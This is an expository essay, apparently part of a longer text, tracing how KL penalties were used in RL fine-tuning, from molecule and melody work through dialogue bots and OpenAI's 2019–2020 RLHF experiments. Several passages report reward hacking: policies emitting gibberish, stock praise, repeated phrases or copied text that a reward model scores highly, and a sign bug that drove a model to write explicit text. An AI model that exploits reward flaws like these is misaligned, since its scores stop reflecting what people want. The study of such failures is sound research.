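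This is stronger evidence for the complete penalty than the melodies provide, although the algorithms also differed in other ways. The full-target version had a learning rate five times as high as the other two. The researchers also found that adding an entropy bonus to the version with log π₀ made it worse at producing valid strings. This is consistent with the full-target result, because the KL penalty gives the log π₀ and entropy terms equal weight, and too large an entropy bonus pushes the policy towards random characters.

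### A large reward against a small prior probability

In a second experiment, Olivecrona and colleagues rewarded strings for similarity to the painkiller celecoxib and set σ to 15. The starting model produced celecoxib about three times in a million. After 200 training steps, celecoxib was the policy's main output. The reward was large enough to outweigh the complete penalty, so the output did not stay varied.

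They then removed 1,804 molecules resembling celecoxib from the data and trained a new starting model, under which celecoxib was about 700 times less likely than before. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about a third of the policy's output was celecoxib and another third was a close analogue with one fewer methyl group. The analogue was about 55 times more likely than celecoxib under the new starting model, a difference of 4.0 nats. Its score was 0.26 lower, which is worth 3.9 nats at σ = 15. These differences nearly cancel, so π* gives the two molecules almost equal probability, as the trained policy did.

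Molecule designers still use this method. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) describes the same form of target in REINVENT4, an open-source molecule design program, where the prior keeps the molecules chemically plausible. Thomas, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery*, compared two ways of using a prior across 23 design tasks. Adding the prior's log-probability to the reward improved validity by up to about 12% but reduced diversity by up to about 20%. A separate KL term improved validity by up to about 18% and diversity by up to about 12%. Both methods slightly reduced how well the models optimised the score.

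The result fits the pattern in the sulphur test, but Thomas and colleagues used forward KL, which averages over the prior's distribution for each character, so the gain in diversity might be smaller with the reverse KL used in RLHF.

*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) describes a music experiment closer to the RLHF setting, though its reward was a network that predicts listeners' enjoyment. The researchers trained a piano model for 200 steps with a KL penalty at β = 0.04. Extending training to 1,000 steps, and then also removing the penalty, raised predicted enjoyment but made the pieces much more alike. In a small study, 14 listeners rated the 200-step model's music about 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than the original model's. Listeners didn't rate the more aggressively trained versions, so the higher predicted scores don't establish that people would enjoy them more.

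Jaques and colleagues also proposed using their method for text, where a model could get stuck repeating a reply such as "How are you?" The 2017 paper's experiments covered only melodies and molecules, although RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* lists the paper under dialogue agents. Jaques and a new group of co-authors tested the method on dialogue in 2019.

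## Tests with people in live chat: dialogue models, 2019

In July 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues published *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots with a KL penalty toward a pretrained dialogue model and tested them in live chats with people. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the study with more data and a revised set of rewards. Both papers use the Way Off-Policy algorithm, which builds on the Ψ-learning used in the melody experiments.

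The dialogue work differed from the melody work mainly in where its training data came from. RL Tuner composed new melodies throughout training, and a program scored each note by rule. A chatbot's reward depends on how a person responds, and the researchers did not want an unfinished bot to learn directly from the public, since users might teach it abusive language. They therefore used offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, collecting conversations first and then training on that fixed set. This let them inspect each bot before releasing it, and define new rewards later and apply them to the same conversations.

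### Why fixed data mislead Q-learning

Q-learning relies on the highest value estimate among the possible next words, and that estimate is often too high by chance. The recorded conversation gives some evidence about the word that did come next, but the network has to extrapolate for most of the other words in a vocabulary of 20,000.

Suppose all 20,000 words are equally good, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 4 on average. With only eight possible actions, as in a typical video game, it would be too high by about 1.4. The method then uses the inflated estimate to calculate the estimate for the previous word, so the error spreads backwards through the sentence.

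An agent that can experiment corrects such mistakes by trying the overrated action, receiving a lower reward than it predicted and reducing its estimate, but an agent with fixed data can't do this. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another, an agent that learned from an expert's recorded actions soon abandoned them for actions it overrated.

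Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a second model to imitate the recorded actions. The agent samples a few candidates from this model and picks the one with the highest estimated value, so it rarely considers actions unlike those in the data.

### How the penalty offsets the error

The dialogue researchers used a pretrained language model as the reference model, because it already modeled which words were plausible, and added the KL penalty to the reward. In the 2020 paper, they divided the task reward by c = 2, which corresponds to β = 2.

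Suppose a sensible next word has a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and an estimated reward of 1. A nonsensical word has a probability of one in a million, but the network wrongly estimates its reward at 4. Ignoring later words, plain Q-learning picks the nonsensical word. Ψ-learning with the penalty scores each word by halving its estimated reward and adding the log of its probability under the reference model. The sensible word scores 1/2 + ln 0.2 = −1.1 and the nonsensical word scores 4/2 + ln 0.000001 = −11.8, so the policy picks the sensible word about 45,000 times as often. The nonsensical word would become the more likely choice only if its estimated reward exceeded about 25.

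As a second safeguard, Way Off-Policy runs the value network five times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and keeps the lowest estimate. The five estimates should differ most where the data are thin, so taking the lowest reduces those estimates most.

The penalty discourages replies that are improbable under the reference model, whether or not the data contain anything similar. A reply can be ordinary English and still resemble nothing in the recorded chats, and the penalty would do little to stop a policy from choosing it because of a bad estimate. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) treats data coverage as a separate condition. Its proofs assume that the recorded data cover every action the reference model might take in the situations the best policy reaches.

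Under that assumption, they prove that Q-learning with a KL penalty can come within ε of the best penalised reward using an amount of data proportional to 1/ε. Results without the penalty typically require 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data instead of twice. But the bound also contains the factor exp(H(H+1)/β), where H is the number of steps. For 30 words at β = 2, this is e⁴⁶⁵, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful. Using deliberately low value estimates removes the factor. The theorem applies to problems small enough to list every state in a table, and a weak guarantee doesn't imply poor results in practice. Still, the theorem supports combining the penalty with cautious estimates, as Way Off-Policy does.

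### Turning users' reactions into a reward

In the 2019 study, researchers put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 14,232 exchanges with users. They then computed rewards from signs that a user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, length and laughter. These signals require no extra effort from the user, but they are only indirect evidence of a good conversation.

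By 2020 the team had 45,179 exchanges, after removing profanity, one-character replies and invalid input. A network trained to predict the emojis in tweets measured sentiment, and a program detected laughter by looking for strings such as "ha" and "lol". Users could also vote each reply up or down on the chat page. Jaques and colleagues used these votes to check 30 candidate rewards and kept eight that seemed to match users' opinions. Conversation length was not among the eight, because upvoted replies did not score higher on it than others.

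### The bot that only asked questions

One reward encouraged the bot to ask questions, since questions are a sign of attentive listening. A reply earned half a point for a question word and another half for a question mark. Without the KL penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn, and its replies were always the maximum length. When a user greeted it with "hey, what's up?", it began its reply with "where did you get??" and later asked "where did you say to me?" A bot trained with the penalty answered the same greeting by wishing the user a great day.

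The unpenalised bot asked constant questions and used broken grammar. The formula explains the questions, which would have earned just as much in perfect English, but not the broken grammar. Jaques and colleagues attributed that to extrapolation error because such phrases did not occur in the data. The penalty discourages both faults, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Better than unpenalised training, worse than no training

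In the 2019 test, 90 crowd workers gave 718 ratings. They scored each bot from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total could range from 5 to 35. In 2020, 80 workers gave 600 ratings after chatting with each bot for at least six turns. The appendix to the 2020 paper reprints the 2019 totals and adds a row for the pretrained model, which makes a direct comparison possible. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the user reactions are in standard deviations from the average:

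| Bot | Total, 2019 | User reactions, 2019 | Total, 2020 | User reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 ± 1.76 | −0.05 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | −0.04 |
| Plain batch Q-learning | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 0.00 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Batch Q-learning, lowest of five estimates | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 0.03 | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 ± 1.55 | −0.02 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.20 |
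| KL-control with Q-learning | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 0.01 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.10 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 0.03 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.25 |

Both KL-control bots scored above every other trained bot in both years. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, favoured the KL-control group in 2019 (F = 4.781, p < .05) and again in 2020 (F = 7.328, p < .005). The tests pooled the bots, so they don't establish that each KL-control bot beat each rival. In 2019 the intervals for plain batch Q-learning and both KL-control bots overlap. (There also appears to be a misprint in the 2019 results. The five averages for plain batch Q-learning add up to 10.92, not 11.91, which would make the advantage of KL-control slightly larger.)

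The pretrained model got higher quality ratings than all of the trained bots. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the trained bots drew better reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but no better quality ratings. The later table shows that their ratings were much worse. The best KL-control bot scored about 4 points below the pretrained model in each year, and the intervals do not overlap. Its advantage over the pretrained model in user reactions was 0.08 standard deviations in 2019, the same as that of one bot trained without a penalty. In 2020 its advantage was 0.14, and that of the lower-rated Ψ-learning bot was 0.29, but the paper gives no intervals for these figures.

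Whether the penalty worked therefore depends on the comparison. It prevented roughly a third to a half of the fall in ratings seen with unpenalised training on the same data. Compared with the model before this training, the penalised model did better on what the reward measured, at least in 2020, but users rated its conversations worse. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards were not sufficient to raise quality ratings, at least with the limited data they had. They argued that the method could still be useful where a bot has to be polite or positive even if some users like it less.

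The experiments also don't show whether a different penalty would have done better. With a very large β, the policy would be nearly identical to the pretrained model and should receive nearly the same ratings. Ratings must therefore recover eventually as the penalty increases, but the 2020 paper reports only β = 2 for the chatbots. Testing several values could have shown whether any produced a better bot than the pretrained model.

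In 2020, diversity fell the most, from 4.05 for the pretrained model to 2.65 and 2.30 for the KL-control bots. Rewards for avoiding repetition made up 30% of the total weight, yet the trained bots repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspected the bots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in the limited data. The KL penalty does little to prevent this kind of narrowing, even though it includes an entropy bonus.

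The choice of reward also affected the totals. The team trained eight more bots with the complete method, each on a single reward, and their totals ranged from 12.05 to 15.48. All eight scored higher than the bot trained with Ψ-learning on the combined reward, and the one rewarded for avoiding repetition scored highest. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals worked better than votes, which users gave too rarely. The totals give little support for this, since the bot trained on votes scored 14.53, while those trained on user sentiment and laughter scored 14.40 and 14.28, with intervals of about ±2.

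### Tests outside the original chats

The poor result for batch-constrained Q-learning is weaker evidence against the method than the table suggests, because Fujimoto and colleagues designed it for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and the dialogue researchers had to adapt it to choosing among words. They thanked Fujimoto in their 2020 paper for approving the adaptation. But Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, called the earlier adaptation naïve and introduced another, which allows an action only if the imitation model gives it more than 30% of the probability of the most likely action.

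They compared the new version with KL-control on nine Atari games, using 10 million recorded moves from one partly trained player. The new version did best in every game, but in most it only matched how the recorded player would do without its random exploratory moves. KL-control often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged, but it performed well in the two games where the estimates stayed stable.

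The Atari result is good evidence that a KL penalty does not by itself make offline Q-learning reliable. It is weaker evidence about language, because the Atari prior only imitated the recorded player, whereas the dialogue prior came from a separate and much larger body of text. Fujimoto and colleagues also did little tuning and said that more might have kept KL-control stable. In addition, the chatbots halved the value of future rewards at each word, while the Atari agents reduced it by only 1% per move, so errors could spread much further back in the Atari games.

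Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) returned to dialogue tasks in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, using the pretrained model GPT-2 small. The model asked questions to identify a picture, losing one point for each round in which the picture remained unclear and two points for each yes-or-no answer. Ψ-learning, adapted from the work of Jaques and colleagues, scored −10.05, only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning at −10.85. The paper's new method, implicit language Q-learning, scored −5.57.

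The new method also stays close to a language model. It multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability for each token by an exponential of the token's estimated advantage, a formula with the same form as π*. Since both methods have this anchor, the gap between them probably comes from how they learned their estimates. Snell and colleagues also found that the anchor was not enough on its own, because a language model still gives extremely unlikely tokens a small probability, and the value estimates for these tokens can be wrong. They added a term to the training objective that pushes those estimates down.

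### A third reason for the penalty

In Jaques and colleagues' work on melodies, the penalty preserved what the model had learned from data and kept its output varied. The hand-written rules were imperfect, but they could score any melody exactly, even a strange one.

The dialogue work kept these reasons and added another. The data included people's reactions to the recorded replies, but the value of any other reply had to be estimated, and the estimates were likely to be worst far from the data. The penalty limited how far the policy could move on the basis of these estimates. Fox and colleagues had already used a KL penalty to counter inflated estimates, but their prior was uniform and their penalty faded as new evidence arrived. Offline training brings no new evidence, so the penalty has to stay in place. A pretrained model can also identify many implausible replies that a uniform prior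 would treat like any other.

The same argument applies to a reward model. Its scores for unfamiliar texts are also guesses, and nobody checks them unless researchers collect more comparisons. The later idea of a reward-model trust region is to keep the policy near the texts on which those scores are reliable.

However, the dialogue results can't show how severe the problem is for a reward model. Q-learning bases each estimate on estimates for later words, so its errors can compound, while a reward model scores a finished text in one step. OpenAI, whose researchers cited the dialogue work, used a reward model in training later in 2019.

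## OpenAI's 2019 experiments: the penalty with a learned reward

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined the KL penalty with a reward model trained on people's choices. They wrote that they were following Jaques and colleagues' 2017 and 2019 papers in keeping the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, but they kept little else from those papers. They used PPO instead of Q-learning, and their policy generated new texts throughout training rather than learning from a fixed set of conversations. They also dropped RL Tuner's discount on delayed rewards, so they trained the policy to maximise the penalised reward for whole texts.

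OpenAI tried the method on four tasks. In two style tasks, the policy was trained to continue a book excerpt with either positive sentiment or vivid physical description. The other two tasks were summarising CNN and Daily Mail news articles and summarising Reddit posts.

### What the penalty was for

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, they also used it as part of the task definition. They asked labellers to choose the most positive and happy continuation in the sentiment task, and the most vivid one in the descriptive task, counting only physical details. The instructions did not mention grammar or whether the continuation followed from the excerpt. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

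Jaques and colleagues had divided the work similarly, using a few rules for melodies and a prior for everything else. The division lets labellers answer a narrower question, though it is still a hard one. In the sentiment task, two labellers agreed on the best of four continuations only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The division also means that β reflects both how far to trust the reward model and how much coherence the policy may lose in exchange for a happier text.

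The validity argument fits this setup better than it fitted the dialogue experiments. Before training began, labellers compared texts that the reference model had written, and the reward model learned from those comparisons. The KL divergence from the reference therefore also measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's data. In the 2019 dialogue study, the recorded chats came from more than 40 models, but the penalty measured divergence from only one prior.

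Ziegler and colleagues also addressed the same problem with what they called online data collection. During training, they sent samples from the changing policy to labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times. This gave the reward model data closer to the current policy, whereas the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the data already collected. They still measured the penalty from the original reference in these runs.

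### The model it was measured from

Ziegler and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, a collection of books, using supervised training. This tuned model was the reference for those tasks, so the penalty kept the policy close to the language of fiction. In their main summarisation runs, they started from GPT-2 without this tuning.

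They also lowered the reference model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. A language model divides its raw token scores, called logits, by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, so a T below 1 widens the gaps between them. If one token is 100 times likelier than another at T = 1, it is about 720 times likelier at T = 0.7 and 10,000 times likelier at T = 0.5. The policy began as a copy of the lower-temperature model, so its divergence from the reference started at zero.

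Lowering the temperature improved the samples and made the penalty stricter, because unusual words became less likely under the reference model. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's released code, describes an informal test in which omitting the temperature scaling made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate.

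Ziegler and colleagues also normalized the reward model's scores so that texts from the reference had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.1, the penalty therefore subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation of reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference. Without this normalization, retraining the reward model during a run could have changed the effective strength of the penalty.

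Hugging Face works through the token-by-token penalty for a three-token response, after an update that changed the tokens' log-probabilities by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. At β = 0.15, the policy gains 0.05 and 0.01 on the first two tokens, which have become less likely, and pays 0.10 on the third. If the text scores 0.4, the penalised reward is 0.36. (The formula printed beside the example omits the penalty's minus sign.)

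The table lists the settings for the main runs. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β automatically to reach it. For summaries, they fixed β.

| Task | Reference model | Temperature | Length in tokens | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2 tuned on BookCorpus | 0.7 | 24 | target of 10 nats |
| Vivid description | GPT-2 tuned on BookCorpus | 0.7 | 24 | target of 6 nats |
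| News summaries | GPT-2 | 0.5 | up to 75 | β = 0.1 |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-2 | 0.7 | up to 75 | β = 0.03 |

Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 nats per token. At that distance, a typical continuation from the policy is about 22,000 times likelier under the policy than under the reference. At 6 nats, it is about 400 times likelier. These large changes in the probability of whole texts come from multiplying modest changes in the probability of individual tokens.

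### A reward with a known optimum

When the reward comes from people, nobody can calculate how well the best possible policy would do, so Ziegler and colleagues began with a test without human feedback. They trained a classifier to predict whether an Amazon review was positive, and used its log-odds as the reward for continuations of book excerpts. Log-odds of 0 mean that positive and negative are equally likely, and log-odds of 2 mean odds of about 7 to 1 in favor of positive. They ran this test on a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

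Because the reward was known, they could estimate the average reward under the target distribution π* without training a policy to match it. They could do this by drawing many continuations from the reference, weighting each by exp(r/β), and taking the weighted average of their rewards. Suppose four samples have rewards of −1, 0, 0 and 2, for a plain average of 0.25. At β = 1, the weights are 0.37, 1, 1 and 7.39, and the weighted average is 1.48. The same weights give an estimate of the divergence, here 0.59 nats. Repeating the calculation for other values of β traces a curve of the highest reward available at each divergence.

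The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Its slope at any point equals β, so β is also the reward gained per additional nat at the optimum. The three-text example shows the same pattern, with mean reward rising by about 1.4 per nat when β fell from 4 to 1, and by about 0.7 per nat when β fell from 1 to 0.25.

Ziegler and colleagues plotted their trained policies against this curve. Policies that had moved further from the reference earned more reward but produced less natural text. After 2 million continuations, the amount used in their main experiments, the policies still fell well short of the estimated optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. When a policy is below the curve, some of its divergence comes from changes that don't raise the reward as much as they could. Two policies at 10 nats can therefore differ in quality, so KL alone is a poor measure of what training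 has achieved.

The estimate works only at fairly small divergences. Weighting N samples can't produce an estimated divergence above ln N, so an estimate of 10 nats requires at least 22,000 samples for every excerpt, and 20 nats would require nearly 500 million. Ziegler and colleagues found that reward continued to rise beyond the range in which they could feasibly estimate the optimum, so it is unknown how close the policies there came to it.

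They used the same classifier to test a learned reward. A simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the highest classifier score, and a reward model was trained on these choices. At a KL target of 8 nats, between 20,000 and 60,000 choices were enough for the policy to score nearly as well on the true reward as one trained on it directly. The comparison kept the target fixed, so it doesn't show how much further the policy could have moved before raising the learned reward stopped raising the true one. The simulated labeller also made no mistakes, so its choices were easier to learn from than those of a group of people who often disagree.

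### Training without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on the classifier's score with no penalty, and it produced gibberish. The paper prints six of its continuations, two for each of three excerpts. All six are the same string, which begins "These These These" and ends with repetitions of "easily", so the output no longer depended on the excerpt. The policy's mean score was about +8.0, which means the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

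They then replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus that had a target of 30 nats. The six printed continuations now differ from one another, but they are still gibberish and all contain the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The mean score was again about +8.0. If the target refers to the entropy of a whole 24-token continuation, that is 1.25 nats per token, about the same as choosing among three or four equally likely tokens each time.

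Splitting the penalty into two terms explains this result. As Jaques and colleagues had noted, the log π₀ term favours realistic choices. An entropy bonus leaves this term out, so nothing kept the policy's output in English, and the policy found many nonsensical strings that the classifier scored highly.

This is strong evidence for the fluency rationale, because removing the penalty destroyed the text and restoring variety did not repair it. It is weak evidence that the penalty preserves useful variety or keeps the reward valid. The entropy bonus brought back some variety, but variety among meaningless strings has no value. The classifier was trained on reviews and had probably seen nothing like these strings, so its near-certainty looks like the error one would expect far from the training data. But the experiment defined the classifier's score as the goal, so there was no separate true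 reward against which to measure an error. Even a flawless judge of sentiment might prefer a list of happy words to a coherent paragraph, so the penalty would still be needed.

The comparison is limited because Ziegler and colleagues did not report a version with log π₀ alone, the condition that produced small, simple molecules in Olivecrona and colleagues' work. They also gave only samples, with no measure of how quality changed between a full penalty and none.

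Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, repeated the ablation with more measurements. They trained GPT-2 with PPO to complete movie reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the reward and OpenAI's method of adjusting β. The figures are averages over five runs. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for GPT-2 to predict, and the last column counts the word pairs that occur only once in all the generated text:

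| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Word pairs used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| Target of 0.02 nats per token | 0.55 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| Target of 0.05 nats per token | 0.59 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| Target of 0.1 nats per token | 0.60 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| No penalty | 0.84 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Without the penalty, the sentiment score rose much further, perplexity increased by about a quarter, and the output became less varied. The policy wrote stock praise such as "worth watching" regardless of the review it was completing. This is a milder failure than OpenAI's gibberish, possibly because Ramamurthy and colleagues trained for only 64,000 steps. Their result supports the argument's point about topicality more than its point about grammar, since the stock phrases are grammatical but don't fit the reviews.

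The perplexity figures need some caution because the penalty rewards text that is likely under GPT-2, and perplexity under GPT-2 measures almost the same thing. A penalised policy will therefore score well on it almost by construction. The count of word pairs is a more independent measure. The table also leaves a wide gap between the weakest penalty and no penalty, so it can't show whether a target of, say, 0.3 nats would have raised sentiment further with little loss of text quality.

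An accident at OpenAI illustrates the same effect of the penalty, and also shows that keeping text natural does not make it acceptable. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Through an interaction that the paper does not explain, the model was then optimized for negative sentiment while training still kept its language natural. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only such text, in natural prose, regardless of the excerpt it was given.

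Fluency remains one of the standard reasons for the penalty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists it along with stable results and protection against reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives only protection against reward hacking.

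### Choosing a distance instead of a price

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. This made the runs hard to compare, because a policy that has moved further from the pretrained model usually has a higher reward. One version of the method could score better than another simply because its policy had moved further.

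For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. At each step, the controller calculates the relative error and limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

It then changes the coefficient in proportion to the error:

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target KL divergence is 10 nats and the policy's is 15. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 11 nats, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1%. At 5 nats, β would fall by 2%, and at 10 it would stay the same.

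Because the error is limited, β takes at least 35 steps to double. That is a small part of a run, which has about 1,950 steps (2 million continuations in batches of 1,024). Hugging Face found that the released code uses a starting β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats for both style tasks and a "horizon" of 10,000. The code multiplies the error by the batch size divided by the horizon, which is 0.102 for a batch of 1,024, close to the 0.1 in the paper.

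The idea of adjusting the penalty coefficient came from PPO. In one version, Schulman and colleagues doubled the coefficient when an update moved the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halved it when the distance was less than the target divided by 1.5. They measured distance from the previous policy because they wanted to limit each update. Ziegler and colleagues made smaller adjustments, based on the policy's total distance from the reference model. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements their version.

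With the controller, the researcher sets a target KL divergence from the pretrained model, and training adjusts β to keep the policy near that target. This is convenient when the scale of the reward is unfamiliar, but the researcher must still decide how many nats are appropriate. A target of 10 nats will produce a policy about 10 nats from the pretrained model whether the reward model is excellent or poor. A fixed β doesn't correct for a poor reward model either, but a target can make matters worse, because when the policy has little reward to gain by moving away from the pretrained model, the controller keeps lowering β until it moves.

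The divergence can also exceed the target. In one run, Hugging Face trained a larger GPT-2 with PyTorch's version of Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the network, and the divergence reached 17.5 nats. PyTorch's Adam makes larger changes early in training than the TensorFlow version that OpenAI used. The controller can raise β by only about 2% per batch, which is too slow to prevent such a sudden jump. With an optimiser that matched OpenAI's, the reproduction closely followed the original learning curves on both style tasks.

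Practitioners later mostly abandoned the controller. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes a return to a small fixed β, or to no KL term in many recipes for reasoning models.

### What the human comparisons can show

In the main style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 human choices and compared the resulting policies with the untuned reference on 1,024 excerpts. A majority of three labellers preferred the trained policy's text 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. They also preferred the sentiment policy 77% of the time to one trained on the Amazon classifier. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

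These results show that a policy can satisfy people's stated preferences while staying within about 6 to 10 nats of its reference. They don't test the penalty, because Ziegler and colleagues trained all the policies with it. They are also weak evidence about fluency, because the labellers answered the same question about style in training and evaluation, and a small loss of coherence might not have changed their votes.

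The printed samples suggest that the penalty preserved sentence structure better than variety. For each of three randomly chosen excerpts, the paper shows three continuations from the sentiment policy and three from the reference. Seven of the policy's nine continuations mention someone smiling, and none of the reference's nine do. In one scene, visitors approach a police officer at his desk, and he smiles in all three of the policy's continuations. Most of the sentences are natural English, although one describes a man as "a good heart man".

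Nine samples are too few to show how narrow the policy had become, but the pattern is what one would expect from reverse KL. If one in twenty of the reference model's continuations mentioned a smile, a policy could produce only those continuations with a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats. That would leave 7 of its 10 nats for other changes.

For summaries, the penalty did not stop the policy from copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source fell from 91.7% to 2.5% for news articles and from 96.3% to 29.0% for Reddit posts. It attributes the copying to labellers, who tended to favour copied text, and to the reward model, which learned from them to give it higher scores.

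A later attempt to reproduce the Reddit experiment, described in ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, had a different result. One summary consists almost entirely of the sentence "We're dating now", repeated many times. The reward model gave it 2.09. Its log-ratio was 19.45 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.03 was 0.58 and the net reward was 1.50. At β = 0.1, the setting for news articles, the net reward would have been only about 0.15. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a language model usually assigns high probability to another repetition, so the later copies probably added little to the penalty. Jaques and colleagues had found the same weakness in molecules made of repeated carbon.

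The researchers described this training as brittle and could not recover the copying behaviour that OpenAI had reported. They had also replaced some of OpenAI's data, part of which had been lost or corrupted. Their result is therefore poor evidence about the original runs, but it shows that a policy can write degenerate text even with the penalty if β is low relative to the reward model's mistakes.

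The comparison of online and offline data collection gives some indirect evidence about whether the learned reward was valid. In the style tasks, a reward model trained only on the reference's texts worked about as well as one also trained on the policy's. Labellers split 50–50 between the two versions on sentiment and 52–48 in favour of the online version on description. The offline reward model was evidently still good enough at a KL of 6 to 10 nats. The penalty may have kept the policy close enough to the reference for the reward model to stay accurate, or the mood of a short passage may be easy to judge however far the policy moves. A run with a much higher KL target could have distinguished between these explanations.

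In summarisation, labellers preferred the policy trained with online collection to the offline one 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, with 60,000 choices in each case. One would expect this if the policy had moved, despite the penalty, beyond the texts that the offline reward model could judge. But the evidence is noisy: on Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so differences between individual runs may be as large as the effect of online collection. Ziegler and colleagues also did not ask people to compare policies trained with different penalty strengths, which OpenAI did in its 2020 summarisation study.

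## How far the reward model can be trusted: varying the penalty, 2020 and after

A year after OpenAI's first experiments, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They varied the strength of the penalty and asked people to judge the summaries.

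### A reference model that already writes summaries

In its 2019 summarisation runs, OpenAI penalised the policy for diverging from plain GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then used this supervised model as the policy's starting point and a frozen copy of it as the reference. The penalty now discouraged the policy from moving away from a model that could already do the task. The supervised model remains a common reference, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which still gives errors in the reward model as the reason for the penalty.

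Stiennon and colleagues gave the penalty two of the three purposes that Ziegler and colleagues had given it: to act as an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to explore, and to keep the policy's summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. They did not list the third purpose, coherence.

The paper doesn't explain the omission, but the new setup suggests two reasons. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model what a summary looks like. Probably more important, the labellers now judged the whole summary, whereas in the 2019 style tasks they had judged a single quality. Their instructions asked them to consider clarity, accuracy and how well the summary captured the post, so an incoherent summary should lose the comparison and the reward model could learn to score it low. If this reading is right, the reward now kept the text coherent, and the penalty was needed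 mainly to protect against the reward model's mistakes.

We can learn little about the entropy bonus from the main evaluations. Stiennon and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token, so each policy produced one summary per post. People judging the quality of that summary couldn't tell whether the policy could still write a different one.

### Varying β with people as judges

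To test different penalties, Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. It was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, most of which involved only human-written summaries and samples from supervised models. About 9,000 included summaries from policies optimised against a reward model, but those policies were only 1.2 to 3.2 nats from their own references. The training data therefore included little of the kind of text a strongly optimised policy might write.

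The paper lists the penalty coefficient and the final divergence for three policies trained against this reward model:

| β | KL divergence from the supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

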